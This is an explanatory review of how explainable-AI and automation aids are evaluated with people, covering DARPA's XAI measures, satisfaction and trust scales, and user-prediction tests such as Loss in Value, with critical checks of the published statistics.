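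Every three minutes the simulation paused, with the aircraft still visible, and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. When students rated their workload above their own average, they went on to resolve fewer of the missed conflicts. A workload rating can therefore give some warning before a failure. But an earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload, and Griffiths and colleagues call for more research before anyone builds systems that adjust to such ratings.

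### Showing operators what the automation is doing

If operators do badly after a failure because they have lost track of what is happening, one remedy is to keep them informed. Ergonomists call automation transparent when users can understand what it is doing or why. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) argues that AI systems that change over time will increase the need for both transparency and explanations, because users' understanding of them will inevitably have gaps.

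Transparency overlaps with explainable AI, but much of the ergonomic research concerns operators supervising vehicles or traffic. In six of the experiments that *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers (about a third), people responded to proposals from the automation. Some chose between plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles, and others accepted or rejected advice on keeping aircraft apart.

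Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, cite two reviews and a meta-analysis in which giving operators the automation's reasons usually improved joint performance. Their own experiment is an exception. On a screen resembling a naval radar display, participants steered a ship among six others, one of which was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its moves. All the ships made about a quarter of their moves at random. After 5 to 35 moves, participants had to name the hostile ship and its behaviour.

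The 126 people in the analysis did eight trials alone and then 16 with an aid that highlighted the most likely culprit from the sixth move onwards. Half also saw a reason, such as a message that Ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves. Everyone worked alone again in the last two trials.

| Measure, with the aid | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 |
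| Moves before deciding | 15.1 | 16.5 |
| Followed the aid, all trials | 86% | 88% |
| Followed the aid when it was wrong | 68% | 74% |

The aid raised people's accuracy from about 50 to 75 percent, well below the 87 percent it achieved by itself. The reasons increased trust but made no measurable difference to accuracy or the other measures in the table. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the experiment could have missed an improvement in accuracy of up to about 7 percentage points.

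Participants seemed to read the reasons, as they paused for 2.3 seconds when the message first appeared, compared with 1.7 seconds on the move before. But the message may have contained little they needed. Participants who picked the right ship also named its behaviour correctly 93 percent of the time, whether or not the aid gave reasons, so they could see the behaviour for themselves once the aid had pointed to the ship.

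The number of matching moves could have been more useful. A message reporting 8 matching moves out of 15, for example, would have hinted that the evidence was weak and the highlight might be wrong. Participants apparently made little use of such hints, since those given reasons rejected wrong highlights no more often than the others did.

Patton and colleagues suggest that keeping track of six ships left people too little working memory to use the reasons. That is plausible, but they measured neither workload nor situation awareness, so the experiment cannot show whether participants were overloaded or had nothing to learn from the message. It also does not show whether the reasons helped people learn the task. In the last two trials, those who had seen reasons were right 50 percent of the time and the others 39 percent, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

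Reading an explanation can add to workload. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that includes 20 papers on explainability, reports that explanations sometimes slowed people down and sometimes increased their cognitive load, particularly when people received several types at once. The same explanation may help an operator who has time to read it but overwhelm one who is busy.

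Measuring these effects together makes it easier to see why an explanation succeeds or fails. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compares types of explanation in a simulator where the situation keeps changing, and measures performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and which explanations people prefer. If two explanations led to equal performance, the workload ratings could show that one took more effort to use, and the preferences could show whether people preferred the less demanding one.

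### Situation awareness as a test of explanations

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) proposes a method for judging explanations based on these measures. It adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness to the user's knowledge of the AI. At the first level, the user knows what the AI has done or decided. At the second, the user knows why. At the third, the user can anticipate what the AI will do next, or what it would do in different circumstances.

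An experimenter can write SAGAT-style questions for each level. In the radar task, the experimenter might ask which ship the aid has highlighted, which moves led it to do so, and whether it would switch to another ship if that ship copied the next three moves. Designers can also use the levels to decide what to explain. Someone who only has to confirm that the aid is working may need only the first level, while someone who must take over from it probably needs the third. Sanneman and Shah add workload and trust because an explanation that answers every question may still take too much effort to read, or lead people to trust the AI more than they should.

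The objection is that situation awareness, workload and trust are all intermediate goals. Employers want controllers to keep aircraft apart, and good questionnaire answers matter only if they lead to that. Sanneman and Shah themselves treat the three as stand-ins for performance, the ultimate goal. A stand-in can improve without performance improving, as trust did in the radar experiment.

Failures may be too rare for experimenters to score operators' responses to them directly. If an aid fails once in 1,000 hours, 50 operators working 20 hours each would together see about one failure. Experimenters can stage extra failures, but operators who see them often will become unusually watchful. With SAGAT, the same 50 operators could answer 1,500 questions in an afternoon, and experimenters could detect a difference between two explanations much sooner.

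That difference matters only if explanations that raise situation awareness also help people recover from failures. The 2014 meta-analysis offers only limited support for this link. More automation tended to lower both awareness and performance after failure, but Onnasch and colleagues counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness, so the awareness scores partly measured performance. A better test would randomly assign people to different explanations, measure their awareness during normal operation, and then make the aid fail once without warning.

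## How DARPA's framework puts explanations to the test

For its explainable AI programme, DARPA planned experiments that would vary the explanation and then measure what users understood, how much they trusted the system and how well they worked. The agency formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021: *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's output and so needs to understand the reasons for it. The call also described measuring an explanation's effectiveness as "a research challenge in its own right".

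### The framework and its measures

In the framework, an AI system takes input from a user's task and recommends something, makes a decision or acts. It then presents an explanation to justify this output, and the user makes a decision based on the explanation. At an airport, for example, the system might examine an X-ray image and recommend opening the bag. To explain why, it might outline one object and display a sentence about its straight metal edge and handle. The screener then opens the bag or lets it pass.

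David Gunning managed the programme. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a set of slides for prospective applicants, lists five measures of an explanation's effectiveness. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, give both the original list and a revised one:

| 2016 measure | What it contains | 2019 version |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Users' ratings of how clear and how useful the explanation is | Users' ratings of completeness, usefulness, accuracy and satisfaction |
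| Mental model | Understanding single decisions and the overall model, judging its strengths and weaknesses, predicting what it will do and how to intervene | Understanding the system and predicting what it will do in new situations |
| Task performance | Whether the explanation improves the user's decisions and performance, plus artificial tasks that test understanding | Success at the tasks the system is designed to support |
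| Trust assessment | Appropriate future use and trust | Knowing when to trust the system's output and when not to |
| Correctability | Identifying errors, correcting them and continuing to train the system | Not listed |
| Not listed | | Explanation goodness: the explanation's features, judged against set criteria |

Correctability was "extra credit" from the start. DARPA ordered the 2016 list roughly by difficulty and expected that most machine-learning methods of the time could not yet let users correct the system's mistakes. The 2019 list also separates performance from understanding more clearly. Under the 2016 list, a team could have counted a good score on an artificial test of understanding as task performance, even if the user did no better at the real job.

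The 2019 list puts the accuracy of the AI model itself under a separate heading, though the 2016 plan already required the evaluator to measure it. DARPA believed that the most accurate machine-learning methods tended to be the hardest to explain, so it wanted to know whether a team had given up accuracy to make its system explainable.

### What came from ergonomics

Ergonomists would recognise most of this plan. People would use the system for the kind of tasks it was built for, and an evaluator would score their performance. The evaluator would also test existing machine-learning methods with a basic interface as a baseline. Gunning and Aha accept that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but insist that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps people.

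Experiments with people are slow, so DARPA also wanted faster checks. Developers would run automated tests as often as they liked, try their explanations on paid online workers perhaps once a month, and run full human-in-the-loop experiments, with more complex tasks, about once a year.

Ergonomists usually varied how reliable the aid was or how much of the work it did. DARPA's main comparison kept the aid the same and changed only the explanation. Tests of understanding also had a larger role than in most experiments on aids. They could show that users had learned something from an explanation even if their answers did not improve during the experiment.

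Neither of DARPA's lists includes the ergonomists' measures of mental workload, situation awareness or speed. A team could count speed as part of task performance, but a team that scored only accuracy would miss the time lost to an explanation that took three seconds to read and changed no answers.

Researchers had also proposed testing explanations on users long before DARPA's programme. MYCIN, an early medical expert system (a program that applies rules and facts collected from specialists), introduced the idea that a computer could explain its advice. In *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) observed that people had come to assume such explanations were needed, although no theory justified their use. They proposed studying what leads people to consult an explanation, including their expertise, the type of explanation and whether they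 agree with the system. They also proposed measuring four effects: how people use explanations, what they learn, how they perceive the system and how well they decide.

Learning corresponds roughly to DARPA's mental model, perceptions to satisfaction and trust, and decisions to task performance. But DARPA's lists don't include a measure of whether people look at the explanation. Its main experimental condition doesn't address this either, because the system explains every output whether or not the user asks.

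In practice, a screener might consult the explanation only after disagreeing with the aid. If both miss the same knife, they agree, so the screener has no reason to open an explanation that might have exposed the mistake. An experiment that displays every explanation automatically could overestimate the benefit of explanations that users have to open.

### What the four conditions can show

Gunning and Aha list four experimental conditions. In one, people use the explainable system without its explanations. In another, they get a full explanation of every output. In the partial condition, the experimenter removes some features of the explanation to find out what each contributes. In the control condition, people use a state-of-the-art system that cannot produce explanations.

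Here are invented results for a screening aid that recommends opening a bag or letting it pass. The full explanation is an outline around the suspicious object plus a sentence describing the object, and the partial explanation is the outline alone.

| Condition | Accuracy of the aid alone | Accuracy of screeners with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Control: non-explainable aid | 90% | 84% |
| Explainable aid, no explanation | 86% | 81% |
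| Explainable aid, partial explanation | 86% | 84% |
| Explainable aid, full explanation | 86% | 85% |

The experimenter measures the effect of the explanation by comparing the full explanation with no explanation on the same aid, which shows a gain of 4 points. Without explanations, performance with the explainable aid is 3 points lower than in the control. An airport that replaced its current aid with the explainable one would therefore gain only 1 point.

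A developer who reported only the 4-point gain would make the new system look like a better purchase than it is, while comparing only the full system with the control would underrate the explanation. If the explainable aid had instead been more accurate than the control, the full system could have beaten the control even if the explanation didn't help.

The partial condition is harder to interpret. Adding the sentence to the outline raises accuracy from 84 to 85 percent. The sentence may contribute little, or it may help as much as the outline does by drawing attention to the same object, in which case people given only the sentence might also have scored 84 percent. To find out, the experimenter would need another partial condition with the sentence and no outline.

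The experimenter also has to decide where the recommendation ends and the explanation begins. Some airport screening software already draws a frame around anything that might be explosive. If the experimenter treats the frame as an explanation and removes it, screeners lose part of what the ordinary aid gives them, and the explanation looks more useful than it is.

Suppose each condition used a different group of 30 screeners, as skilled and as varied as the inspectors in earlier examples. Each difference would then be uncertain by about ±4 points, so the experiment would probably miss the net gain of 1 point.

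Using the same screeners in every condition would reduce the number needed. But they would carry anything they learned from the explanations into the condition without explanations, so the experiment would underestimate the explanations' benefit.

DARPA's four conditions lack two useful comparisons. No condition has people working without an aid, so the results cannot show whether the aid helps at all. If unaided screeners got 86 percent right, every version of the aid in the table would make them less accurate. There is also no condition with an uninformative explanation. People might do better with a sentence on the screen because it makes them pause and look again. Showing them a sentence of the same length with no useful content would test this.

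### The problem areas and the teams

DARPA chose two problem areas. The first is data analytics, in which an AI system picks out events of interest from large collections of video, images and other data. An intelligence analyst then decides which items to report and which to investigate further. The analyst has to reject false alarms and notice when the model's performance drifts as the data change. The task is similar to baggage screening because each item can have a known answer, so the experimenter can count hits and false alarms.

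In autonomy tasks, the AI system controls something like a simulated drone. An operator reviews what it did on past missions, with explanations, then decides which future missions to give it. The experimenter can use a simulator to find out which decisions were right, since there are no stored answers. Suppose an operator decides whether to send the drone on each of 20 new missions. The experimenter then runs all 20, including those the operator turned down, and the drone completes 14. An operator who always sent the drone would have been right 14 times. If this operator was right 17 times, the explanations may have helped them learn when the drone fails, though the experimenter would have to compare this operator with others who reviewed the same missions without explanations.

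In data analytics, an explanation can help with the decision about the item it describes. In autonomy, it describes a mission that is already over, so the operator has to remember it and apply it to a different mission. An explanation that works well for one purpose may not work for the other.

Eleven developer teams built the systems. Five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy, and three on both. Their explanations took different forms. The Rutgers team explained a model's decision by showing well-chosen examples from its training data. The Raytheon BBN team's system answered questions about images and gave its reasons in words and by highlighting parts of the image. The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) team built displays that divided a drone's flight path into segments and explained each one.

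The US Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. A psychology team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) reviewed theories of explanation, developed measures and advised the developers and the evaluator. DARPA originally asked for a computational model that could predict how effective an explanation would be, which might have reduced the need for experiments. By 2019 the programme's schedule listed a theoretical model instead.

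In the 18-month first phase, developers chose their own test problems and ran their own experiments, using a template from the Naval Research Laboratory. Each team could choose a problem that suited its system, but could also choose one likely to make its explanations look good. Results on different problems are also hard to compare. If one team's explanation adds 6 points on questions about photographs and another's adds 2 points on a strategy game, the first explanation may be better, or its task may have left more room for improvement.

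DARPA planned to solve this in the 30-month second phase by having every developer work on common problems set by the government evaluator. Gunning and Aha instead say that the developers and the evaluator both selected the problems. Sharing the choice may have been unavoidable with systems as different as a drone controller and a program that answers questions about films, but it made a direct ranking of the explanations less likely.

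### The chain from explanation to performance

*Metrics for Explainable AI*, by Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman of the psychology team, proposes how satisfaction might lead to better performance, which DARPA's five measures do not themselves explain. In its account, a good explanation that satisfies the user helps them develop a good mental model of the AI, which in turn helps them perform well and trust the AI appropriately. Users may begin with too much or too little trust and adjust it as they learn what the system can do.

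Each link in this chain is a hypothesis that could be wrong. A screener could find an explanation clear and satisfying without learning when the aid makes mistakes. Another could learn that the aid misses knives seen edge-on but have no time to check for them. Performance can also improve without better understanding, such as when an explanation just makes people follow an accurate aid more often. Hoffman and colleagues cite research by Berry and Broadbent in which people controlled a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even wrong understanding of it.

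Even if every link holds, satisfaction may be a poor guide to performance. Suppose satisfaction correlates at 0.5 with understanding, understanding correlates at 0.5 with performance, and satisfaction affects performance only through understanding. If the relationships are linear, satisfaction correlates with performance at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in performance.

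Hoffman and colleagues suggest that researchers first examine the mental models of 10 to 12 representative participants. If those with better models also perform better, later studies could save effort by measuring performance instead of testing understanding. But with 12 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so a study this small would often miss a real link and would probably exaggerate the strength of any link it found.

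The journal version of the paper, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), is more cautious about the chain. It calls the diagram deficient as a psychological model and says that researchers should test the assumption that good performance means good understanding. It also notes that people rarely make sense of a system from a single explanation. They may reach an understanding in many ways, and some may not know what they need to ask.

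Both versions treat curiosity as part of this process and include a checklist of reasons for requesting an explanation, such as surprise at what the AI did. The checklist would provide some of the information Dhaliwal and Benbasat wanted about when people seek explanations. It could also reveal a harmful effect, since too much detail in an explanation may overwhelm people and discourage them from asking more.

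Hoffman and colleagues divide performance into three levels. At the task level, researchers measure how well people and the AI do the job together, for example by counting successes within a set time or the trials needed to reach a set standard. At the user level, they measure how well the person can predict what the AI will do or explain its unusual outputs. At the work-system level, they study the person and the AI as part of a workplace, for example by comparing productivity with current practice or measuring how easily the person can steer the AI and correct its mistakes. This level therefore includes correctability, which DARPA dropped from its 2019 list.

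An explanation can succeed at one level and fail at another. It might help screeners judge more bags correctly but leave them no better at predicting which bags the aid will flag. It might also slow them down enough to create long queues, which would make it a failure for the airport.

People's willingness to adopt a system is weak evidence that its explanations improve their work. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the most powerful test of the work system may be how easy it is to get people to adopt it, and an aid that nobody uses is indeed worthless. But they also say that many users may adopt a system because its shallow explanations satisfy them.

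### Goodness and satisfaction

The psychology team separated the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Researchers who did not build the system judge goodness by answering yes or no to seven statements about the explanation, such as that it is detailed enough and that it shows how accurate the system is. Users who have worked with the system report their satisfaction by rating similar statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

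The two can differ because they involve different people in different situations. An independent researcher with plenty of time might approve a paragraph about how an X-ray aid detects metal, while a screener with a few seconds per bag might rate it 2 for usefulness. But the checklist does not completely separate the two, because one of its statements is that the explanation is satisfying, and an outside judge can only guess whether a user would agree.

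The 2018 satisfaction scale has eight statements, so scores range from 8 to 40. The 2023 version leaves out the statement that the explanation helps the user judge when to trust the system, which reduces the maximum to 35. Researchers therefore cannot compare total scores from the two versions directly.

Hoffman and colleagues tested a draft with nine statements in two steps. At a DARPA meeting, 35 people rated whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They were mostly researchers, and they were judging the questions rather than using them to rate an explanation. The team then converted the share of people who chose "essential" or "useful" into a score called the content validity ratio:

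Content validity ratio = 2 × share − 1

The ratio is 0 if half the raters support a statement and 1 if they all do. The four averages for different groups of raters ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, so about 72 to 80 percent of the ratings were favourable. Two averages fell below the 0.50 threshold that the paper cites, though Hoffman and colleagues considered the agreement reasonably high for a sample of this size. The method was also lenient, because it counted "useful but not essential" as support. The team dropped a statement about irrelevant details after many raters found it confusing.

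The paper also reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86. Alpha measures how consistently people answer the different questions on a scale, and researchers usually regard 0.86 as good. If the questions vary about equally, alpha depends on their number, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

With eight questions, an alpha of 0.86 implies an average correlation between questions of about 0.43. The paper gives an average of 0.71, which would imply an alpha of about 0.95, so one of the figures is probably wrong. The reported correlations between single questions and the total range from 0.41 to 0.76, which fits an average of 0.43 better.

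A high alpha would not show that the scale measures satisfaction, because people also answer consistently when several questions are nearly the same. The paper reports alpha right after the ratings from the DARPA meeting, before describing any use of the scale on explanations. If alpha was calculated from those ratings, it shows only that people who rated one question as important tended to rate the others as important too.

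In the second step, eight students and junior researchers at IHMC used the scale to rate "good" and "bad" explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions. Experts wrote the good explanations, and the research team wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and included irrelevant details and some errors. Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00.

These results contain two more puzzles. The good average is above 40, the highest possible score on eight questions. The volunteers may have used the nine-question draft, which has a maximum of 45. The paper also gives the test statistic for the difference as F(1,6) = 0.455 with p < 0.08. An F of 0.455 gives a p value of about 0.53, while an F of 4.55 gives 0.077, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. *Measures for explainable AI* does not resolve either puzzle, because it omits all these figures and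 describes the team's evaluations only as small-scale.

If F was 4.55, the difference of 12.75 points has a 95 percent interval from about −2 to 27. The best estimate is that the scale separates good explanations from bad ones by a wide margin, but the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard. This evidence does not support the preprint's conclusion that the scale is valid.

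The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were deliberately poor. Even so, scores for the bad ones varied over three times as much as scores for the good ones, perhaps because some volunteers did not notice what was wrong. One bad explanation was that computers predict a hurricane's path by looking up the routes of past hurricanes that started in the same place. Someone who knew nothing about forecasting could easily find this clear, complete and satisfying.

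A satisfaction score can therefore be a useful sign that an explanation is confusing or leaves out what users want to know, but it cannot show that the explanation is true. Neither step tested the causal chain's prediction that people who give higher ratings understand the system better or perform better with it. *Measures for explainable AI* warns that people may feel satisfied when their understanding is flawed, and calls for more research on whether the scales are valid.

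A higher score on the 2023 paper's trust scale is not always better. One of the scale's eight statements about the AI tool includes "I can count on it to be correct all the time," and a well-informed user should disagree with that if the tool is right 80 percent of the time. The paper also suggests measuring trust repeatedly during an experiment, because a single rating at the end cannot show how trust changed after an error.

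### Measures and pass marks

Someone has to decide what score on a measure is good enough, and Hoffman and colleagues call that threshold a metric. They give the example of surgeons' success rates, where the threshold depends on the type of operation. A surgeon who succeeds in fewer than 90 percent of carpal tunnel operations might be in trouble, while a spinal surgeon with a 90 percent success rate would seem a miracle worker.

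The psychology team did not set pass marks for its measures because, in its view, pass marks "come from policy". A score of 28 on the seven-question satisfaction scale means that the user somewhat agreed with the statements on average, but it does not show whether the user is ready to work with the system. A hospital might reasonably require more evidence of understanding than a company that uses AI to sort holiday photographs.

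An organisation that sets a pass mark also has to decide how certain it wants to be that a system meets the mark. Suppose an airport requires screeners using an aid with explanations to find at least 90 percent of weapons. In a test they find 92 percent, with a margin of error of ±3 points. Their true rate could be as low as 89 percent, so the airport would have to either accept some risk of falling short or pay for a larger test.

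An average can also hide the most serious mistakes. *Measures for explainable AI* asks whether the errors that remain when a system reaches 95 percent might be the more harmful ones. At an airport, they could include failures to detect weapons that someone has carefully hidden. The airport might therefore set a separate pass mark for bags containing such weapons.

Even if each measure has a pass mark, evaluators must still decide what to do when the measures conflict. If an explanation raises satisfaction by 4 points and lowers accuracy by 2, DARPA's framework provides both results but no rule for deciding whether the explanation is an improvement.

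## Testing whether the user understands the system

DARPA's 2016 plan called its tests of understanding "artificial decision tasks". In these tasks, the user predicts what the system will do on a new item, says where it will fail, or proposes how to correct the system. The experimenter scores these answers for accuracy and speed, as on any other task.

The experimenter can score a prediction using only a record of the system's outputs, because the correct prediction is whatever the system does. Scoring a judgement about failure also requires knowing the right answer to the item. The experimenter can score a correction by applying it and running the system again on new items.

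Some researchers leave speed out of their measures. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) left it out because they wanted people to think carefully and because timing would penalise those who like to take in all the information before answering.

The experimenter also has to decide whether users see the explanation of an item before they predict the output. An outline around one object in a bag almost reveals that the aid will flag the bag. In a stricter test, users study explanations of earlier items and then predict the output for new ones without help.

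### Predicting the aid's answer and knowing the right one

Suppose an aid for inspecting machine parts tends to miss hairline cracks. For a part with such a crack, the right answer is "defective", but the right prediction of the aid's answer is "sound". The two rarely differ when the aid is good, so people can do fairly well on a prediction test without knowing anything about the aid.

In one example, inspectors who are 70 percent accurate have to predict the answers of the aid that is 80 percent accurate. They know nothing about the aid, so they predict that it will give the same answers they would. The table shows their average scores on 200 images if their errors are independent of the aid's, along with the results of two kinds of learning. In one, an explanation teaches inspectors about the hairline cracks, and they correctly expect 12 more of the aid's errors. In the other, the explanation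 teaches them nothing about the aid but raises their own accuracy at inspecting parts to 80 percent.

| Images | Correct predictions, no learning | After learning about the aid | After learning to inspect better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 on which the aid is right | 112 | 112 | 128 |
| 40 on which the aid is wrong | 12 | 24 | 8 |
| All 200 | 124 (62%) | 136 (68%) | 136 (68%) |

The total score is the same after both kinds of learning. Only the images that the aid gets wrong show which inspectors learned about the aid, so an experimenter should include plenty of these images and score them separately.

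Even on those images, an inspector can predict the aid's answer correctly without realizing that the answer is wrong. The untrained inspectors predict 12 of the aid's 40 errors only because they make the same mistakes themselves. Asking inspectors to classify each part themselves, as well as predict the aid's classification, solves this problem. If the aid classifies a cracked part as sound, an inspector who answers "defective" and predicts "sound" has anticipated the error, while one who answers "sound" to both questions has made the same error.

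### Explaining a game-playing agent

A team at Oregon State University, one of DARPA's developers, tested understanding in two ways in one experiment. For *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues asked 124 people to watch an agent play a simple war game. The agent, a program that had learned from 30,000 practice games, controlled a tank surrounded by four objects and chose which one to attack. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points when friends were harmed. None of the participants studied computer science or had taken a course in AI.

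The researchers compared four groups. One saw no explanations, and another saw saliency maps, which highlighted the features of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw reward bars, which showed how many points the agent expected to gain or lose from each source, such as destroying an enemy fort. The fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's target and gave a reason, then saw what the agent did and any explanation their group received.

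At the end, participants described in writing how the agent worked, and the researchers gave each description a mental-model score. They awarded 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added a few points for subtler observations and subtracted some for misconceptions. Two researchers separately coded a fifth of the descriptions and agreed on about 90 percent of the codes.

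People who saw both explanations scored higher than people who saw none (p = 0.005). The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 7 to 38. Neither explanation alone raised scores significantly, although the groups that saw reward bars, when combined, scored higher than the groups that didn't.

The bars also helped some people notice a flaw in the agent. During training it had sometimes attacked friends at random, and it still predicted that it would lose points this way after the random attacks had stopped. Only eight participants noticed this error, and all eight had seen the bars. But people who saw the bars rated the task as more mentally demanding than did people who saw only saliency maps.

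A high score may reflect knowledge of games as well as knowledge of this agent. The four main ideas are what the designers wanted the agent to do, and somebody who knows the game could guess most of them. Among participants who did not see reward bars, those with experience of strategy games or engineering tended to write better descriptions.

By contrast, no group was reliably better overall at predicting the agent's decisions, and nobody seemed to improve with practice. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. Some people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen, while people without explanations could use a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy.

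In the fourth decision, the agent's move differed from the sensible one. An enemy tank threatened a friendly city, but the agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. Only 19 of the 124 participants (15 percent) predicted its move, when random guessing among the four objects would give 25 percent. (The paper also says that 77 percent were wrong, but 19 right answers imply 85 percent.) Participants did worse than chance because many expected the agent to destroy the tank, as a good player would.

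Thirteen of the 19 people who predicted the move correctly had seen reward bars. Only about one in five of the people who saw the bars predicted it, compared with one in ten of the others, so the bars may have helped a little.

Reward bars have helped more when the questions were more direct. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants judged which of two rewards an agent prioritised. The bars improved their answers in both a Pacman game and a driving game. Adding a summary of the agent's behaviour did not improve the answers further overall. The bars display the agent's preferences, so people can answer these questions almost directly from what they have just seen. To predict a move, they must also work out how several preferences combine in a new situation.

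### Finding the agent's faults

The Oregon State researchers came to think that people needed both explanations and a method for studying them. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) adapted such a method from the debriefings the US Army devised for soldiers in the 1970s. A facilitator explains the rules and the agent's objective. Before each stretch of play, the user says what should happen. Afterwards, the user describes what happened, explains why, and suggests how the agent could do better.

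In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested whether this review helps people find faults. They randomly assigned 65 experienced strategy-game players to work with or without it. Everyone watched the same agent lose a game and studied the same explanation, a diagram of the moves the agent had considered and the results it expected. The diagram contained ten known faults. In one, the agent expected two new soldiers from a building that could produce only one per round.

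| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall (share of the ten faults found) | 23% | 8% |
| Precision (share of reports that matched a fault) | 18% | 12% |

Much of the gain came from making more reports. If people without the review had made 13.2 reports with their precision unchanged, they would have found about 17 percent of the faults, so the extra reports account for roughly 9 of the 15 points. The improvement in precision was only just significant (p = 0.046). According to the paper's abstract, people using the review were almost six times as likely to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their average recall was about three times as high.

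More than four in five of their reports matched none of the ten faults. Some may have described real weaknesses that were not on the list, since the researchers had told participants to count anything they thought was a problem. But even with help, most people missed most of the known faults.

Both groups saw the same explanation, so a developer who tested the explanation without the review would have found it much less useful. The review combined several changes, and the experiment does not show which of them helped. Participants had to answer more questions and finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and they could label the problems they found.

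Both groups predicted the agent's decisions before seeing them, and predicting may also have taught them something. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues suggest in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that predicting makes people think actively about an agent instead of going along with it, although their studies did not isolate this effect. If they are right, a prediction test overstates how well people would understand a system if nobody asked them to predict its decisions.

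### When there are many possible outputs

An inspection aid has two possible answers, so a prediction is either right or wrong. When a system has more possible outputs, scoring predictions only as right or wrong discards a lot of information. Koujalgi and colleagues had 86 people predict four moves by an agent playing a version of noughts and crosses on a board of 36 squares, where the aim was to get four in a row. The numbers of correct predictions for the four moves were 10, 3, 3 and 80. When nearly everybody is wrong or nearly everybody is right, an experimenter is unlikely to see a difference between explanations.

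Many of the wrong predictions were close. Only three people named the agent's second move, but 62 percent chose the same other square, which the agent had rated among its best options. Koujalgi and colleagues therefore propose giving partial credit based on the agent's own ratings. Their most detailed measure is Loss in Value:

Loss in Value = agent's value for the move it chose − agent's value for the move the person predicted

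A correct prediction has a loss of zero. At the first decision in the Oregon State tank game, the agent's expected scores for its four options were 31, −28, −284 and −313 points. Someone who predicted the second-best option would have a loss of 31 − (−28) = 59, and someone who predicted the third-best would have a loss of 315. Right-or-wrong scoring treats these two errors as equal, and a measure based on ranks would make the second error only twice as bad as the first.

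A researcher can use the measure only if the system assigns values to the options it rejects. The measure also doesn't help when everyone taking the test makes the same choice. In the board-game experiment, partial credit revealed one significant difference between explanations where there had been none. On the first move, people who saw one particular pair of explanations made worse predictions than the others, according to the rank-based measure (p = 0.042). A single result like this could easily be due to chance when researchers test several moves and measures. Koujalgi and colleagues also rescored the predictions from the tank game and found no difference between the four groups, so crude scoring probably does not explain why the explanations failed to improve predictions there.

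In *Loss in Value* (2025), Hamid, Dodge and colleagues used the measure to compare two versions of an agent's explanations in the same kind of board game. Thirty-four people used the original version and 35 used a revised one, and each predicted 17 moves. The groups differed visibly on only one move with right-or-wrong scoring, but on six with Loss in Value.

The revised version included a list of the five moves the agent had rated highest on its previous turn. For three of the six moves, the game had changed little, and a move from the list was usually a good prediction. For the other three, the latest move had changed the game, and people who had seen the list chose outdated moves from it significantly more often than people who had not.

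Loss in Value also makes it hard, again, to distinguish knowledge of the system from skill at the task. When an agent plays well, it gives high values to good moves. A strong player who ignores the agent and always names a good move will therefore have a low loss. To test knowledge of the agent, an experimenter needs positions in which the agent prefers a bad move.

Language models can produce an almost unlimited range of outputs, so researchers often ask people to predict how an answer would change if the question changed. Suppose a model advises against a drug and gives the patient's kidney disease as the reason. The user then predicts what the model would advise for a patient with healthy kidneys. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues extended this test from yes-or-no questions to longer written answers. The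 models' explanations helped people predict news summaries but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions.

### Does good prediction show understanding?

Somebody could copy from the list of five moves and predict well while the game went as expected, without knowing why the agent preferred those moves. An experimenter who had tested only the three favourable positions would have concluded that the list improved understanding.

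Changing the situation and asking for a reason are both good ways to detect this kind of shortcut. *Measures for explainable AI*, the 2023 paper by Hoffman and colleagues, recommends that people rate their confidence in each prediction and explain it in their own words. It also says that researchers need a clear rationale for choosing the test cases.

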